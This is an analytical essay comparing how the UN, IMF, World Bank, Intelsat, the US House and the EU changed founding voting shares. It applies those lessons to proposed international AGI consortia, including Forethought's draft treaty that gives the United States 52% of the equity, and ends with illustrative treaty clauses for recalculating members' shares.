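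Both rules depend on a quantity that members had already agreed should matter and that a statistical office measures independently. The IMF's quota formula also uses official statistics, but it is only advisory. Independent measurement didn't prevent disputes in the 1920s, when members of Congress from states that stood to lose seats attacked the census. A count is easier to defend when members have accepted the rule before they see the figures.

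The changes are also small once the rule is running. EU members' shares usually move by less than a tenth of a percentage point in a year, so a government would gain little by fighting over any one update. The House's first change was much larger. Missouri lost three of its 16 seats at once, and Congress might have accepted the change more easily in two stages.

Both groups of losers had some time to adjust. The EU gave Poland a long transition, while Congress applied its new rule to a future census instead of the disputed one. The losers in the House also got freer redistricting, and those in the EU got a right to more discussion. These concessions helped get the rules adopted, but members did not have to offer new concessions at each recalculation.

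Courts and shared interests make such rules easier for members to accept. American states belong to one country, and its federal courts can enforce its constitution. The EU has its own court, which can annul a law that did not receive the required majority. Its members also share a market and vote on hundreds of subjects, so a government that loses one vote can expect to win others. A consortium of rival states might have neither a court with such powers nor enough shared interests.

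Population is also a natural measure for people who elect a common legislature. *New method of calculating a qualified majority*, from Germany's statistical office (Destatis), links the Lisbon rule to the principle of "one citizen - one vote". Governments have not accepted that principle for the world as a whole. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so if the IMF allocated votes by population, the American share would fall by about three quarters and the United States would lose its veto.

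## Why some founding shares changed and others did not

The table compares the cases so far and adds the World Bank, whose members agreed to change their voting shares in 2010 and 2018.

| Case | What was to change | Whose consent it needed | If members agreed on nothing | Outside option | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council, 1963–65 | Four more elected seats | Two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members | Old seats stay | No other body with its powers | 20 months from vote to entry into force | Seats added, vetoes unchanged |
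| Security Council, since 2005 | New permanent seats | As above | As above | As above | 21 years so far | No change |
| IMF reform of 2010 | Six points of quota share | 85% of the votes, and the US Congress | Old shares stay | Few other crisis lenders | Five years | Shares moved, US veto kept |
| IMF reviews since 2016 | Another realignment | As above | As above | As above | Ten years so far | An equal increase, not yet in force |
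| World Bank, 2010 and 2018 | More votes for emerging economies | 75% of the votes for new shares | Old shares stay | Many other development lenders | Two rounds in ten years | China's share doubled, most others moved little |
| Intelsat | American majority and veto | Two thirds of members, with two thirds of quotas | Interim terms continue | European satellites, planned by 1969 | Four years from first conference to treaty | US votes capped at 40%, veto ended |
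| US House | Seats after the 1920 census | Congress and the president | Old seats stay | None | Nine years | Automatic reapportionment |
| EU Council | Votes based on population | Every member state | Negotiated votes stay | Leaving the EU | 13 years from first agreement to full use | Double majority |

In all eight cases, the existing shares stayed in force if members reached no agreement. This default helped anyone who wanted to delay, but it cannot explain why only some of the shares changed.

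### Legal thresholds

Voting thresholds cannot explain why governments agreed to change founding shares at some times and not at others, because the thresholds stayed the same. The rule for amending the UN Charter now looks almost prohibitive, but the 1965 enlargement of the Security Council passed under the same rule. IMF members needed 85% of the votes both in 2010, when they agreed to shift quota shares, and in 2023, when they did not.

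The World Bank offers a further test, because the United States cannot block new shares there alone. Approving them takes 75% of the votes, and the United States has less than 16%. The Bank's 2020 review still ended without a realignment. Vestergaard and Wade (2025) report in *How Western states keep the lead in the World Bank* that directors with more than half of the votes wanted to end the review without changing any shares, while directors with just over 20% wanted to continue work on a change. The rest took no position. A simple-majority rule would therefore not have produced a realignment that year either.

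High thresholds tend to prevent changes more by discouraging governments from proposing them than by defeating them in a vote. Except at Intelsat, every reform that needed a veto holder's consent left that member's veto in place, because negotiators rarely spend years on a plan they expect one government to reject.

### Divided challengers

States that want change can also fail because they disagree with each other. In 2005 the G4 and the African Union both wanted six new permanent seats on the Security Council, but they split over the veto and neither had enough votes alone. In the 1920s no single plan for the US House could beat the existing distribution. By contrast, African and Asian states went into the 1963 vote with a text they had negotiated with other regions, and European governments entered the Intelsat talks with a common position on voting.

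The World Bank's members are divided too, according to the Development Committee's *Report to Governors at the Spring Meetings on the 2025 Shareholding Review* (2026). The Bank's formula gives 80% weight to GDP and 20% to contributions to its fund for the poorest countries. By this formula, 45 of the 189 members have too small a share and 144 have too large a share. Applying it fully would reduce the shares of those 144, except for the smallest poor countries, which the Bank protects from dilution. Many developing countries therefore have no reason to support a realignment that would mainly help China and other large economies.

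This explanation fits most of the cases, but the division is partly a result of what was on offer. Every state in a region can hope for a turn in an elected seat, whereas a permanent seat for India would give Pakistan nothing and might leave it worse off. The African and Asian states of 1963 might have quarrelled just as badly over permanent seats.

### Domestic ratification

The US Congress held up the IMF reform for years after other governments had accepted it. But it approved the World Bank's 2010 reforms in 2012, according to *When It Comes to the AIIB, US Focus Should Be the MDBs*, a June 2015 Center for Global Development post about the new Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB). Those reforms also raised China's share, so general hostility to China cannot explain the delay at the IMF. The money involved and Republican objections to large IMF loans are better explanations.

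The need for ratification explains why some changes were delayed better than it explains why others failed. In these cases, no legislature or referendum permanently stopped a change in shares that governments had agreed. French and Dutch voters rejected the European constitution in 2005, but the Treaty of Lisbon later included its voting rule. Fear of rejection may have discouraged some agreements. In 2005, for example, American diplomats warned that the Senate would ask hard questions about a larger Security Council.

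### Lipscy's theory of outside options

In *Renegotiating the World Order*, the political scientist Phillip Lipscy starts with the options that dissatisfied members have outside an institution. He compares international institutions to firms and argues that policy areas, like markets, differ in how many competitors they have.

Governments, charities and banks of any size can give development aid, so the field is competitive. Crisis lending favours a single large institution, because the lender must watch the whole world economy, have a lot of money ready at short notice, and impose conditions so unpopular that governments prefer to leave them to an international body.

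Competition then affects how members bargain. If members of a development bank can easily get what they want elsewhere, they can credibly threaten to leave or withhold money, so the bank has to adjust or lose them. Members of a crisis lender have no good alternative and must tolerate an outdated division of votes. The theory predicts that institutions in competitive fields will change quickly or decline, while those without competitors can stay rigid for decades and remain strong.

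Lipscy tests this by comparing the World Bank with the IMF. His earlier article, *Explaining Institutional Change*, says the two have identical membership and internal rules, so a difference in results should come from their different work. In the early 1980s Japan demanded more votes in both and threatened to withhold contributions. Lipscy finds that it got what it wanted much faster at the Bank. He also finds that Germany, Italy and Japan have had fewer IMF votes for the size of their economies than the wartime Allies in the G7, as one would expect of an institution whose members have no alternative to it.

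The comparison is clever, but the two institutions' rules differ slightly. The Bank needs 75% of the votes to issue new shares, while the IMF needs 85% to change quotas. This alone could make the Bank quicker to change, since no single member can block new shares there. But the Bank's members, unlike the IMF's, can insist on keeping their percentage when it raises capital, which could slow change.

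Vestergaard and Wade suggest a different reason why the Bank has sometimes moved before the IMF. The Bank created a third board seat for sub-Saharan Africa in 2010, and the IMF agreed to one only in 2023. They think the Bank may have acted sooner partly because campaign groups focus more on a development bank than on the IMF. If so, the Bank may respond to public pressure as much as to the risk of losing members.

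Lipscy's theory fits Intelsat well, since the Europeans won better terms once they had plans for their own satellites. It fits the US House badly, because Congress adopted automatic reapportionment even though no state could leave the Union. The Security Council also grew in 1965, although it had no competitor.

A believable threat to leave does not always work. In 1984 the United States threatened to leave UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, where it paid the largest share of the budget but had one vote, like every other member. The US wanted decisions to require the support of major contributors. The other members refused, so it left and stayed away for nearly twenty years. An American official had predicted that the threat would speed up reform, but Lipscy dates serious reform to 1999.

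### How votes at the World Bank changed

The next table shows voting shares in the World Bank's main lending arm, from figures that Vestergaard and Wade compiled. "Developing and transition countries" is the Bank's category, which includes rich members such as South Korea and Singapore.

| Member or group | Before 2008 | After the 2010 reform | After the 2018 reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2.78% | 4.45% | 5.71% |
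| India | 2.78% | 2.93% | 2.93% |
| United States | 16.34% | 15.98% | 15.87% |
| Germany | 4.48% | 4.04% | 4.07% |
| Japan | 7.84% | 6.89% | 6.83% |
| Developing and transition countries | 42.60% | 47.19% | 47.40% |

China's share doubled, but India's hardly changed. The 2018 reform moved only about half a percentage point from rich countries to the developing group, and part of this offset an earlier loss, because some countries had not bought the shares they were allotted in 2010. The total movement between countries was about three times as large, mostly within the developing group, from members such as Saudi Arabia to China.

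In exchange for more votes at the World Bank, China accepted worse terms as a borrower. The Trump administration rejected the Bank's request for more capital in October 2017, then supported it in April 2018 as part of a package that charged better-off borrowers more and shifted lending towards poorer ones. The US Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, called it "a package transaction", TRT World reported. China's vice finance minister supported the capital increase but had reservations about the new lending policies. The United States could accept a larger Chinese vote because it got the lending changes it wanted and kept its veto over amendments to the Bank's Articles.

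Lipscy's theory can explain the speed of these changes, but it explains their size less well. China received the increase agreed in 2010 sooner at the Bank than at the IMF, but its share of votes at the Bank is still slightly below its share at the IMF, which is about 6.1%. The Bank then made no change in its 2020 and 2025 reviews, when its borrowers had more alternatives than before.

Rivalry with China seems to have outweighed competition from other lenders. Some of Vestergaard and Wade's interviewees said the United States and most of its G7 allies would not let China's share rise "even by a single decimal point". One said Japan "would rather sink to the bottom of the sea" than be overtaken by China. Britain and France also risk losing their own board seats if large emerging economies move up the ranking. Two failures in a row count against Lipscy's theory, even though he could reply that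 it describes long-run tendencies and need not fit every review.

### Did rival lenders speed up IMF reform?

China and other emerging economies created new lenders while Congress was delaying the IMF reform. China's president, Xi Jinping, proposed the AIIB in 2013, according to the Washington Institute. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* reports that 21 Asian countries signed a memorandum in October 2014 to create the bank. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa also announced the New Development Bank in 2014.

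The Obama administration tried and failed to keep its allies out of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), according to American Banker's *U.S. Failure to Stop China Bank Unmasks Fight Over World Finance*. Britain, France, Germany and Italy decided to join in March 2015. That month the US Treasury secretary, Jacob Lew, told Congress that its delay in approving the IMF reform was pushing emerging powers to build their own institutions, MercoPress reported. He argued that the reform would help convince these countries to stay "anchored in the multilateral system", according to Dunya News' *US credibility at risk if IMF reforms not approved*. In June Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, said Congress was "largely at fault", MarketPulse reported.

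Others thought China would have created the AIIB anyway. The Center for Global Development called the link to the IMF "almost certainly wrong", because the IMF does not finance roads and power stations. It pointed out that China was already the World Bank's third-largest shareholder, and that developing countries had long asked for more infrastructure money, which the United States opposed. Roberts (2015), in *Would China Have Launched the AIIB If Congress Had Approved IMF Reforms*, agreed about China's motives, though he opposed the IMF reform.

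Lew's and Roberts's statements are weak evidence of China's motives, since each was arguing for or against a vote in Congress. The Center for Global Development is more persuasive because it supported the IMF reform and still rejected a convenient argument for it. Frustration over votes may have made China more eager to lead its own bank, but the demand for infrastructure loans was reason enough to found one.

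The AIIB gave supporters of the reform a new argument, but there is little sign that it decided the vote in Congress. The timing means the new lenders could have influenced Congress, which passed the reform in December 2015, nine months after the European allies broke ranks and in the month when the AIIB's founders planned to establish it. But the administration had asked for the reform before Xi proposed the AIIB, and Republicans gave way only after winning conditions on large IMF loans.

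After these banks opened, IMF members completed two reviews without any realignment, which suggests that competition from the banks did not put strong pressure on the IMF. The new banks do not seem to have satisfied China either, because it asked for a larger IMF share in 2023 and again in October 2026. They made it easier for countries to borrow for development but left the dispute over IMF votes largely unchanged.

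The Chiang Mai arrangement is closer to a real competitor for the IMF. Southeast Asian countries, China, Japan and South Korea began it in 2000, after the Asian financial crisis, to lend each other foreign currency in an emergency. But members can borrow only part of their allotment without an IMF programme, so they still depend partly on the IMF. This supports Lipscy's view that crisis lending is hard to compete in. The arrangement's influence on the IMF reform of 2010 is hard to isolate because it began ten years earlier and the global financial crisis came in between.

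### The case for founders' privileges

Powerful states have alternatives that weak ones lack, so they may leave or never join an organisation that treats them like everyone else. The United States never joined the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, because the Senate did not approve the treaty that created it. In 1945 the Senate voted 89 to 2 to approve the UN Charter, which gave the United States a veto.

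The League also lost Brazil over rank. In 1926 it proposed to give Germany a permanent seat on its Council but refused one to Brazil and Spain. As Lipscy recounts, it offered them "semi-permanent" seats, which they could hold as long as the League's Assembly kept electing them. These seats were much like the compromises governments now discuss for the Security Council. Both countries announced they would leave, and although Spain changed its mind, Brazil never returned.

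The Trump administration has followed a similar pattern, withdrawing from 66 international bodies early in its second term but staying in the IMF. GZERO Media argues that the administration opposes institutions it cannot influence or whose priorities conflict with its own. Critics of the American veto have to consider whether the United States, the IMF's largest contributor, would stay without it.

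Stable votes also make promises more believable. The World Bank borrows on financial markets at low rates partly because rich shareholders back it. These shareholders have less reason to commit capital for decades if borrowers might later gain a majority and loosen the lending rules. An executive director from a rich country asked Vestergaard and Wade, "Since when do the customers control a bank?" The law article *Weighted Voting* calls the system essential for the efficient operation of the IMF and the Bank.

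Frequent renegotiation has drawbacks too. The Bank's talks up to 2010 took directors hundreds of hours and staff thousands, and left many members exhausted when the next review began. When the division of votes is settled, directors and staff can use that time for lending.

States that complain about founders' privileges have also granted them to themselves. China holds 26.4% of the votes in the AIIB, enough to block decisions that need three quarters of the vote. The New Development Bank's founding agreement keeps its five founders' combined voting share at 55% or more, however many other countries join. These states seem to have objected more to who held the privileges than to founders having them.

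### The costs in legitimacy and compliance

The League's history gives this defence less support than it first seems to. Germany, Japan and Italy had permanent Council seats when they left in the 1930s, and most Council decisions needed unanimity, so each had a veto. A privileged seat did not keep them in once they wanted to conquer their neighbours. Brazil left because the existing permanent members would not share their status, so its departure is as much an argument against entrenchment as for it.

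States also tolerate losing some of their voting share. The World Bank's 2018 reform reduced the shares of 92 countries, including the United States, and the Bank had 189 members both then and in 2026. The United States stayed in Intelsat after losing its majority and its veto. However, most of the losses at the Bank were tiny, and commercial satellites mattered less to national security than the Security Council does. These examples therefore don't show that a founder would accept a smaller share everywhere.

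Keeping a powerful member satisfied can disadvantage the others. GZERO Media reports that the IMF scaled back its work on climate and gender under American pressure, and some members reportedly felt they had to avoid discussing climate. The IMF also lent Argentina $20 billion in 2025 at American urging. *The Global Democratic Deficit* (2026), a working paper, notes that Argentina's financing revived the criticism that powerful countries use such institutions for their own purposes.

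Some officials and researchers expect this to damage the institutions' legitimacy, meaning members' belief that they ought to accept decisions they dislike. Nordquist and Christoph (2024), in *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, predict that members will see the IMF's 2028 review as illegitimate if it leaves the formula and vote shares unchanged. Chapman (2025), a British minister, used her speech *World Bank Group and International Monetary Fund 2025 Development Committee plenary* to ask for more votes for low-income countries and for ways to protect the Bank's "enduring legitimacy", even though Britain would probably lose from a realignment. These predictions and opinions do not measure how much legitimacy an institution has lost.

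Some dissatisfied countries also appear to be looking elsewhere. In October 2026 The Straits Times' *High debt, growing strains put focus on need for new development approaches* reported that developing countries were seeking answers outside the IMF and the World Bank. India's finance minister said that her country still wanted multilateralism but was "not waiting for it". The reasons it gave were mostly debt, climate change, inequality and falling aid. A fairer division of votes might have led to better policies on these problems, but the countries might equally have looked elsewhere because rich governments had less money to offer.

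Compliance is even harder to judge from such reports. A convincing study would compare members with similar economies and debts but different vote shares, and check whether the under-represented ones break rules or withhold money more often. It would also have to allow for the possibility that a country follows the IMF's conditions because it urgently needs a loan, even though it thinks the IMF is unfair.

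A proposal published by the Atlantic Council is meant to limit both kinds of risk. It would postpone larger vote shares for China and other emerging economies until international relations improve, and meanwhile give developing countries more influence on the boards and in choosing managers. This would preserve Western support but let the states that benefit from delay judge when relations had improved enough.

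### How much these cases can prove

The enlargement of 1965 shows that five vetoes do not make Charter amendments impossible, and the US House shows that shares can change even when members cannot leave. But eight cases are far too few to measure how much each explanation matters, especially as they are not independent. The same governments appear in most of them, and the IMF and the World Bank influence each other's reviews.

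The explanations also tend to occur together. In the Intelsat talks, the challengers were united, had a growing outside option, and held a written promise of new terms. The United States also needed ground stations in other countries. Because all four factors were present, it is not possible to tell from this case whether any one of them would have been enough or all were necessary.

Comparisons within one institution or between similar ones are more informative. The Security Council had the same amendment rule in 1963 and 2005, so the rule is a poor explanation for the different results. But the proposed seats and the number of UN members had changed. The IMF and the World Bank have nearly the same members and do different work, although their voting rules also differ.

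These cases are mostly well-known organisations that survived long enough for members to argue over their shares, so they are not a random sample. Including bodies that collapsed early, or that states never founded because they could not agree on the initial shares, might lead to a different conclusion about whether founders' privileges help.

The next reviews, due by the end of 2028 at the IMF and in 2030 at the World Bank, will be a useful test of Lipscy's account of competition. If the Bank shifts votes again and the IMF does not, his account will look stronger. If neither does, the rivalry between the United States and China will be the better explanation for both.

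## Founding shares in a proposed international AI project

Several authors have proposed ways for a group of states to jointly own an advanced AI system. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note with a draft treaty attached, has the most detailed division of votes among the proposals considered here. It would give the United States 52% of the equity and votes in proportion.

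The note is about a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. The project would then go on to build superintelligence. This is a much larger project than an AI adviser that only answers questions, but some of the votes would concern the same matters, such as what values the system should have and when to release a new version.

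The author describes the note as a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. The percentages are one researcher's guess at what the United States might accept, and no government has proposed them.

### A majority for the United States

The plan has nine founders. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence with each other, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Countries "in good standing" would receive some equity without paying for it, if they had not trained very large AI models without permission or attacked a member.

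| Holder | Equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| Eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Later buyers, sold in stages | 23% | Countries only, not companies |

The author's main reason for the American majority is feasibility. He thinks the most likely alternative to an international project is American domination, whether the government or private companies build the AI. He also expects a small group to reach agreement faster, as one did at Intelsat. He leaves China out of the founding group because he presumes the United States would refuse to include it. He leaves Taiwan out because its absence might make China more willing to join later. Both could still buy equity as ordinary members.

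He admits that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get some meaningful international control. The nine founders have about 9% of the world's people and would hold 67% of the equity. Africa's 54 UN members, with some 1.6 billion people, would share about 2.4% if every UN member were in good standing. Of that, 1.4 points would come from the half of the 10% that the plan divides equally among countries, and about one point from the half that it divides by population.

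African governments could also buy equity, but it would be expensive. On current trends, Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the project had to raise that much, each 1% of the equity would cost at least $10 billion. A country would need more than 1% of the investment to have a representative on the board of governors.

### What 52% allows

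Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. In the draft treaty, these include choosing the company that develops the AI, setting limits on the AI's values, deploying a model, enforcing the members' agreements and amending the treaty.

The United States could block any amendment alone, since all the other holders together have only 48%. It could also block enforcement against itself if it broke the rules. To reach the two thirds needed to pass an amendment, it would need another 14.7 percentage points. The eight other founders together have 15, so the nine founders could amend the treaty even if every other country objected.

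These figures assume that all the equity carries votes, but companies cannot vote. The draft treaty also lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only, so the 10% for countries in good standing may carry no votes when non-members hold it. The table shows how the American share would rise if only voting equity counted.

| Equity that carries votes | American share of the votes | Can the United States reach two thirds alone? |
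|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52.0% | No |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 57.8% | No |
| All except the 23%, which companies have bought | 67.5% | Yes |
| The founders' equity only | 77.6% | Yes |

In the third row, the United States has 52 of the 77 points that carry votes, just over two-thirds. For it to reach two-thirds, companies would need to buy 22 of the 23 points, or only 12 if the equity for countries in good standing carried no votes.

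The last two rows could also describe the project's first months, before anyone had bought the 23%. If unsold equity did not count, the United States could by itself choose the developer, set limits on the AI's values, and amend the treaty, including the rule that divides the votes.

As a safeguard against this, the main text of the note also requires two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to major decisions. The United States would therefore need the support of five others, and any four founders could block a decision. The draft treaty omits this requirement, probably because of an oversight in a rough draft. Without it, the largest founder could in some circumstances change the bargain alone.

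The plan also includes physical safeguards in case the United States tries to seize the project once it has succeeded. Half of the data centres would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founders would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. If technically possible, each founder would hold an encrypted part of the model, and six founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model.

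These safeguards could matter more than the votes. If one founder could use the switches alone, New Zealand would have a veto over running the system, however little equity it held. The author does not specify whether one founder could do so, and he doubts that the United States would accept the switches.

### A treaty meant to be temporary

The draft treaty is an interim arrangement. Members would have to make definitive arrangements within five years of developing AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. If necessary, an expert committee would decide whether the project had reached AGI. The committee could delay the deadline by setting a high standard for AGI, though not beyond 2045. The draft does not specify who would appoint the committee.

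The idea comes from Intelsat. The draft has a deadline but, unlike Intelsat's interim agreement, it does not specify who would call the talks or whether the interim terms would continue until members replaced them.

If the talks failed, some members could argue that the interim shares should continue, while others could argue that the project no longer had a valid basis for making decisions. The first reading seems more natural because the draft sets no expiry date. It would also favour the United States, which would keep its majority and could block new terms if members had to adopt them as an amendment.

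A second difference is that the other founders of an AGI project could not count on gaining from waiting. European governments at Intelsat expected to have better technology by the time of the talks. Five years after AGI, however, the United States might be further ahead of the other founders than at the start, especially if its majority of the votes had decided how members used the system.

The author lists what he wants from the project roughly from most to least important. Political feasibility comes first, and avoiding locking in major decisions where possible comes last. This order helps explain why the draft is precise about the first division of votes but vague about the second.

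### What other proposals provide

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a highly secure facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. They want all countries to be able to join and to share the benefits fairly. They propose no voting rule, and so no way to change members' shares. They suggest that many countries could take part in the ban on outside development while only a few take part in the most advanced research. Which few are chosen could matter as much as how votes are divided.

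In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) compare four kinds of institution. The one closest to a consortium with a shared adviser is a "Frontier AI Collaborative", which would develop or buy advanced AI and give underserved countries access to it. They propose no voting weights or amendment rule. When discussing a body to set safety standards, they warn that a club of like-minded states can make decisions more easily but may find it harder to recruit other countries later. This also applies to Forethought's nine founders, who would ask China to join a project whose rules they had already written.

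*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a public research institution named after the European physics laboratory. Its founders would be EU states, other European states and Canada. Votes on its board could depend partly on how much each country invests, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. Admitting more members could require separate supermajorities of all full members and of the founders, which would let the founders protect the original mission.

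Petropoulos and colleagues also want the institution to agree in advance on events that would trigger changes in its governance. For example, much more dangerous models could lead to stricter oversight or security checks. They argue that members would otherwise have to design such changes under great pressure. Their examples all concern what the AI can do. They propose no trigger tied to changes in members' relative strength and no rule for resetting the voting weights, although a member could presumably gain votes by investing more.

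*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving development to one or more companies and encouraging people and governments everywhere to buy shares in them. Countries could then gain or lose influence through ordinary share trading, without a treaty amendment or ratification. Of these proposals, this one makes shares easiest to change, at least for buyers with enough money. Bostrom acknowledges that people in poorer countries would each have very little influence, though he thinks they would have even less in a project that the United States ran alone.

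Founders could still entrench themselves. Bostrom's example has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, and he suggests reserving the 1,000-vote class for key parties as founder shares. If all the other shares had one vote each, whoever held just over 0.1% of the company in founder shares would have a majority, so foreign governments could buy almost the whole company and still lose every vote. Bostrom gives no procedure for revising the classes, and he has said that he proposed the model for comparison with others, without a very high level of conviction.

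Another proposal, the *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, would recruit members by offering "significant economic and decision-making benefits" to the first seven AI companies and states that join. This could help an organisation get started, but it would also give those seven privileges to defend when later members asked for equal treatment.

### How an AI adviser differs from a bank or a council

If an AI adviser made the states that control it richer, a rule for recalculating shares would be less useful than it was in the older bodies. Suppose one member has 52% of the members' combined output, and better access to the adviser adds two percentage points to its annual growth. After ten years it would have about 57%, so a formula based on output would give it more votes, which is the opposite of what reformers want from a formula at the IMF.

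Intelsat's rule of basing shares on use could also fail if a consortium had limited computing power and rationed questions by voting share. A member with 52% of the votes would ask about 52% of the questions, so recalculating votes from use would leave it with about 52%, however many questions the other members wanted to ask.

Outsiders might also have no comparable adviser, and some of these plans are designed to prevent them from building one. Under Forethought's draft, members could not train AI above a certain size without the project's approval. Non-members that did so would lose their equity and be shut out of AI-related trade. Hausenloy and colleagues would outlaw all advanced AI development outside their proposed facility.

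Safety is a serious argument for such a monopoly, because a project without close rivals could pause to test a dangerous system with less risk of losing its lead. But if Lipscy is right that competition makes institutions adjust, the monopoly would also remove one of the main pressures to change the founding shares. States that want the safety benefits would have to accept that the shares would be harder to change, or find another way to keep them adjustable.

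No African country would be a founder under Forethought's plan. Many governments already worry about being left out, and in September 2026 African leaders asked the General Assembly for a say in AI rules. The Security Council held a special meeting on AI the same week, with industry leaders among the speakers, the Los Angeles Times reported.

The technology may also change faster than governments can amend a treaty. In 2023 Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ computing operations for training a model outside their proposed facility. The limit in Forethought's 2026 draft is 10²⁷, a thousand times higher. Part of the difference may be because the plans aim to prevent different things, so it is only a rough sign of how fast the technology is changing. IMF members took five years to bring an agreed change in quotas into force. If a consortium took as long to change its members'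 votes, the system they were voting on could be obsolete before the change took effect.

Bostrom argues that if AI improved very quickly, governance that relied entirely on ordinary regulation would fall behind. Much would then depend on the judgment of the people in charge. This makes control over routine decisions more valuable than it looks from the vote shares alone. Under Forethought's plan, the other founders could help block a major decision, but the United States would decide routine matters, perhaps including urgent questions that nobody foresaw when the list of major decisions was written.

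### Why founding shares might matter less

An AI adviser's answers are easier to share than votes or money. If a consortium's adviser found a treatment for a disease, sharing it with one more country would cost almost nothing and leave no less for the others. For this reason, Hausenloy and colleagues want all members to receive their project's scientific results, which they expect to be its first product. A country with 0.1% of the votes could then benefit as much as the largest founder.

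Sharing answers works best for science and medicine. Advice on how to win a trade negotiation loses much of its value once the other side has read it, and a state would not willingly share advice on its own defences. Even some scientific results could be dangerous. Hausenloy and colleagues would check research before releasing it to scientists outside the facility, including those from member countries, so someone would have to decide what to withhold. Small shareholders would probably benefit much more from answers that everyone wanted to share than from the rest.

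Rivals may also catch up. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given performance level falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a system that cost $10 billion to train would cost about $100 million four years later, which many governments could afford. Petropoulos and colleagues point to DeepSeek, a Chinese company with relatively few resources, as evidence that the richest developer does not always win.

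A cheaper copy would protect an excluded state only if the leading system had not moved far ahead by then. A system a few years old might be good enough for medical or economic advice, but in a negotiation or a conflict, the state with the newer adviser could have the advantage every time. Open models, which anyone can download and run, would also have to stay close behind the best systems to protect an excluded state. If they did, a small founding share would matter little, but a treaty banning large training runs could stop developers from producing new open models.

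The largest founder may need the others, too. Forethought's earlier report on Intelsat argues that the United States depends on its allies more for AGI than it did for satellites. Under the 2026 plan, countries in the chip supply chain could threaten to withhold processors or chipmaking machines, or to supply China instead. Other governments could threaten to bar their citizens from working on American AI projects, close their markets to American AI, or build a rival together, as European countries did with Airbus. Many skilled researchers might also be reluctant to help build AGI for just one country.

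The author thinks that such threats look unlikely today but would become more plausible if governments believed AGI was close. Even so, he expects these eight countries to settle for a combined 15% of the equity. One explanation is that each has a lot to lose from carrying out a threat against the United States. Another is that their interests differ, and American negotiators could offer each a separate deal. He therefore recommends that other democracies form a coalition before approaching Washington.

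The suppliers' bargaining power would probably be greatest before they signed. The United States would gain a more secure supply of chips from the project, and the author suggests that suppliers might even promise to sell the most advanced ones only to the project. After that, they could no longer threaten to sell elsewhere without breaking the treaty. They would still control the factories, which the United States could not quickly replace, but the legal position would favour the largest shareholder.

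African countries have a weaker version of the same leverage. Botswana's president, Duma Boko, linked his demand for a say in AI rules to the critical minerals, rare earths and energy that the technology needs, many of which come from developing countries. A single exporter that held back supplies could lose its customers to another country. A group of exporters could ask for more, but its members would have to agree on what to demand, as the African Union did over Security Council seats in 2005. They would then have to decide what they would accept if they didn't get it.

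## Treaty clauses that would let a consortium change its shares

Founders could include in the treaty a rule for changing the shares, before anyone knows who will gain from it. Small differences in the rule's wording can determine who can block a change. Different rules are easier to compare when applied to the same invented consortium.

### Five founders and fifteen newcomers

Five states, A to E, found a consortium to own an AI adviser. Over the next ten years, fifteen more states join. They help pay for the system and may ask it questions, but the founding terms give them no votes. The founders agreed at the start on a measure of what each member's share should be. After ten years, this measure gives the founders 55% in total and the newcomers 45%. For simplicity, every founder's share falls by the same proportion.

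| Member | Founding share | Measured share after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 22% |
| B | 20% | 11% |
| C | 15% | 8.25% |
| D | 15% | 8.25% |
| E | 10% | 5.5% |
| Fifteen newcomers together | 0% | 45% |

Suppose important decisions need 85% of the votes, as they do at the IMF. At the founding, A and B can each block such a decision alone. After the change, only A could. B therefore has a strong reason to resist, even though A loses more votes.

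The next table shows who could stop the change under five different clauses.

| Clause | If members agree on nothing | Who can stop the newcomers from getting 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment by 85% | Founding shares stay | A, B, or any two of C, D and E |
| Review in year ten, with no default | Founding shares stay | The same members, or any one founder if the review needs consensus |
| Yearly recalculation unless two thirds suspend it | Shares follow the measure | A with B and one other founder, or A with C and D |
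| Founding shares expire unless 85% extend them | Measured shares apply | A, B and any two others, acting together |
| A 30% cap, and 45% of votes reserved for newcomers | Reserved votes wait for newcomers | Whoever can block admissions |

### Amendment by 85%

The simplest treaty has no separate clause on shares, so members can change their shares only by amending the treaty. Either A or B alone can block an amendment, but C cannot, because the other members together hold exactly the 85% needed to pass it. An amendment to change the shares needs the votes of A, B and at least two other founders, all of whom would lose from the change, while the states that would gain have no vote.

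If the treaty required *more than* 85%, C and D could each block the amendment alone. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers AI chips with built-in rules that states could change by vote. It incorrectly treats n − k votes as enough to block a change that needs k of n votes. With k = 85 and n = 100, that would be 15 votes, but a state needs 16.

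The paper's political argument doesn't depend on this. The argument is that major states will probably insist on a blocking share, because other states could otherwise collude against them. For example, the others might slow down a type of chip that mainly one state uses, to make that state share its technology.

### A review with no default

A treaty could require members to reconsider the shares in year ten without specifying what happens if they disagree. If they did disagree, the founding shares would continue. If the review required consensus, even E, with 10% of the votes, could block a change, so changing the shares through the review could be harder than through an ordinary amendment.

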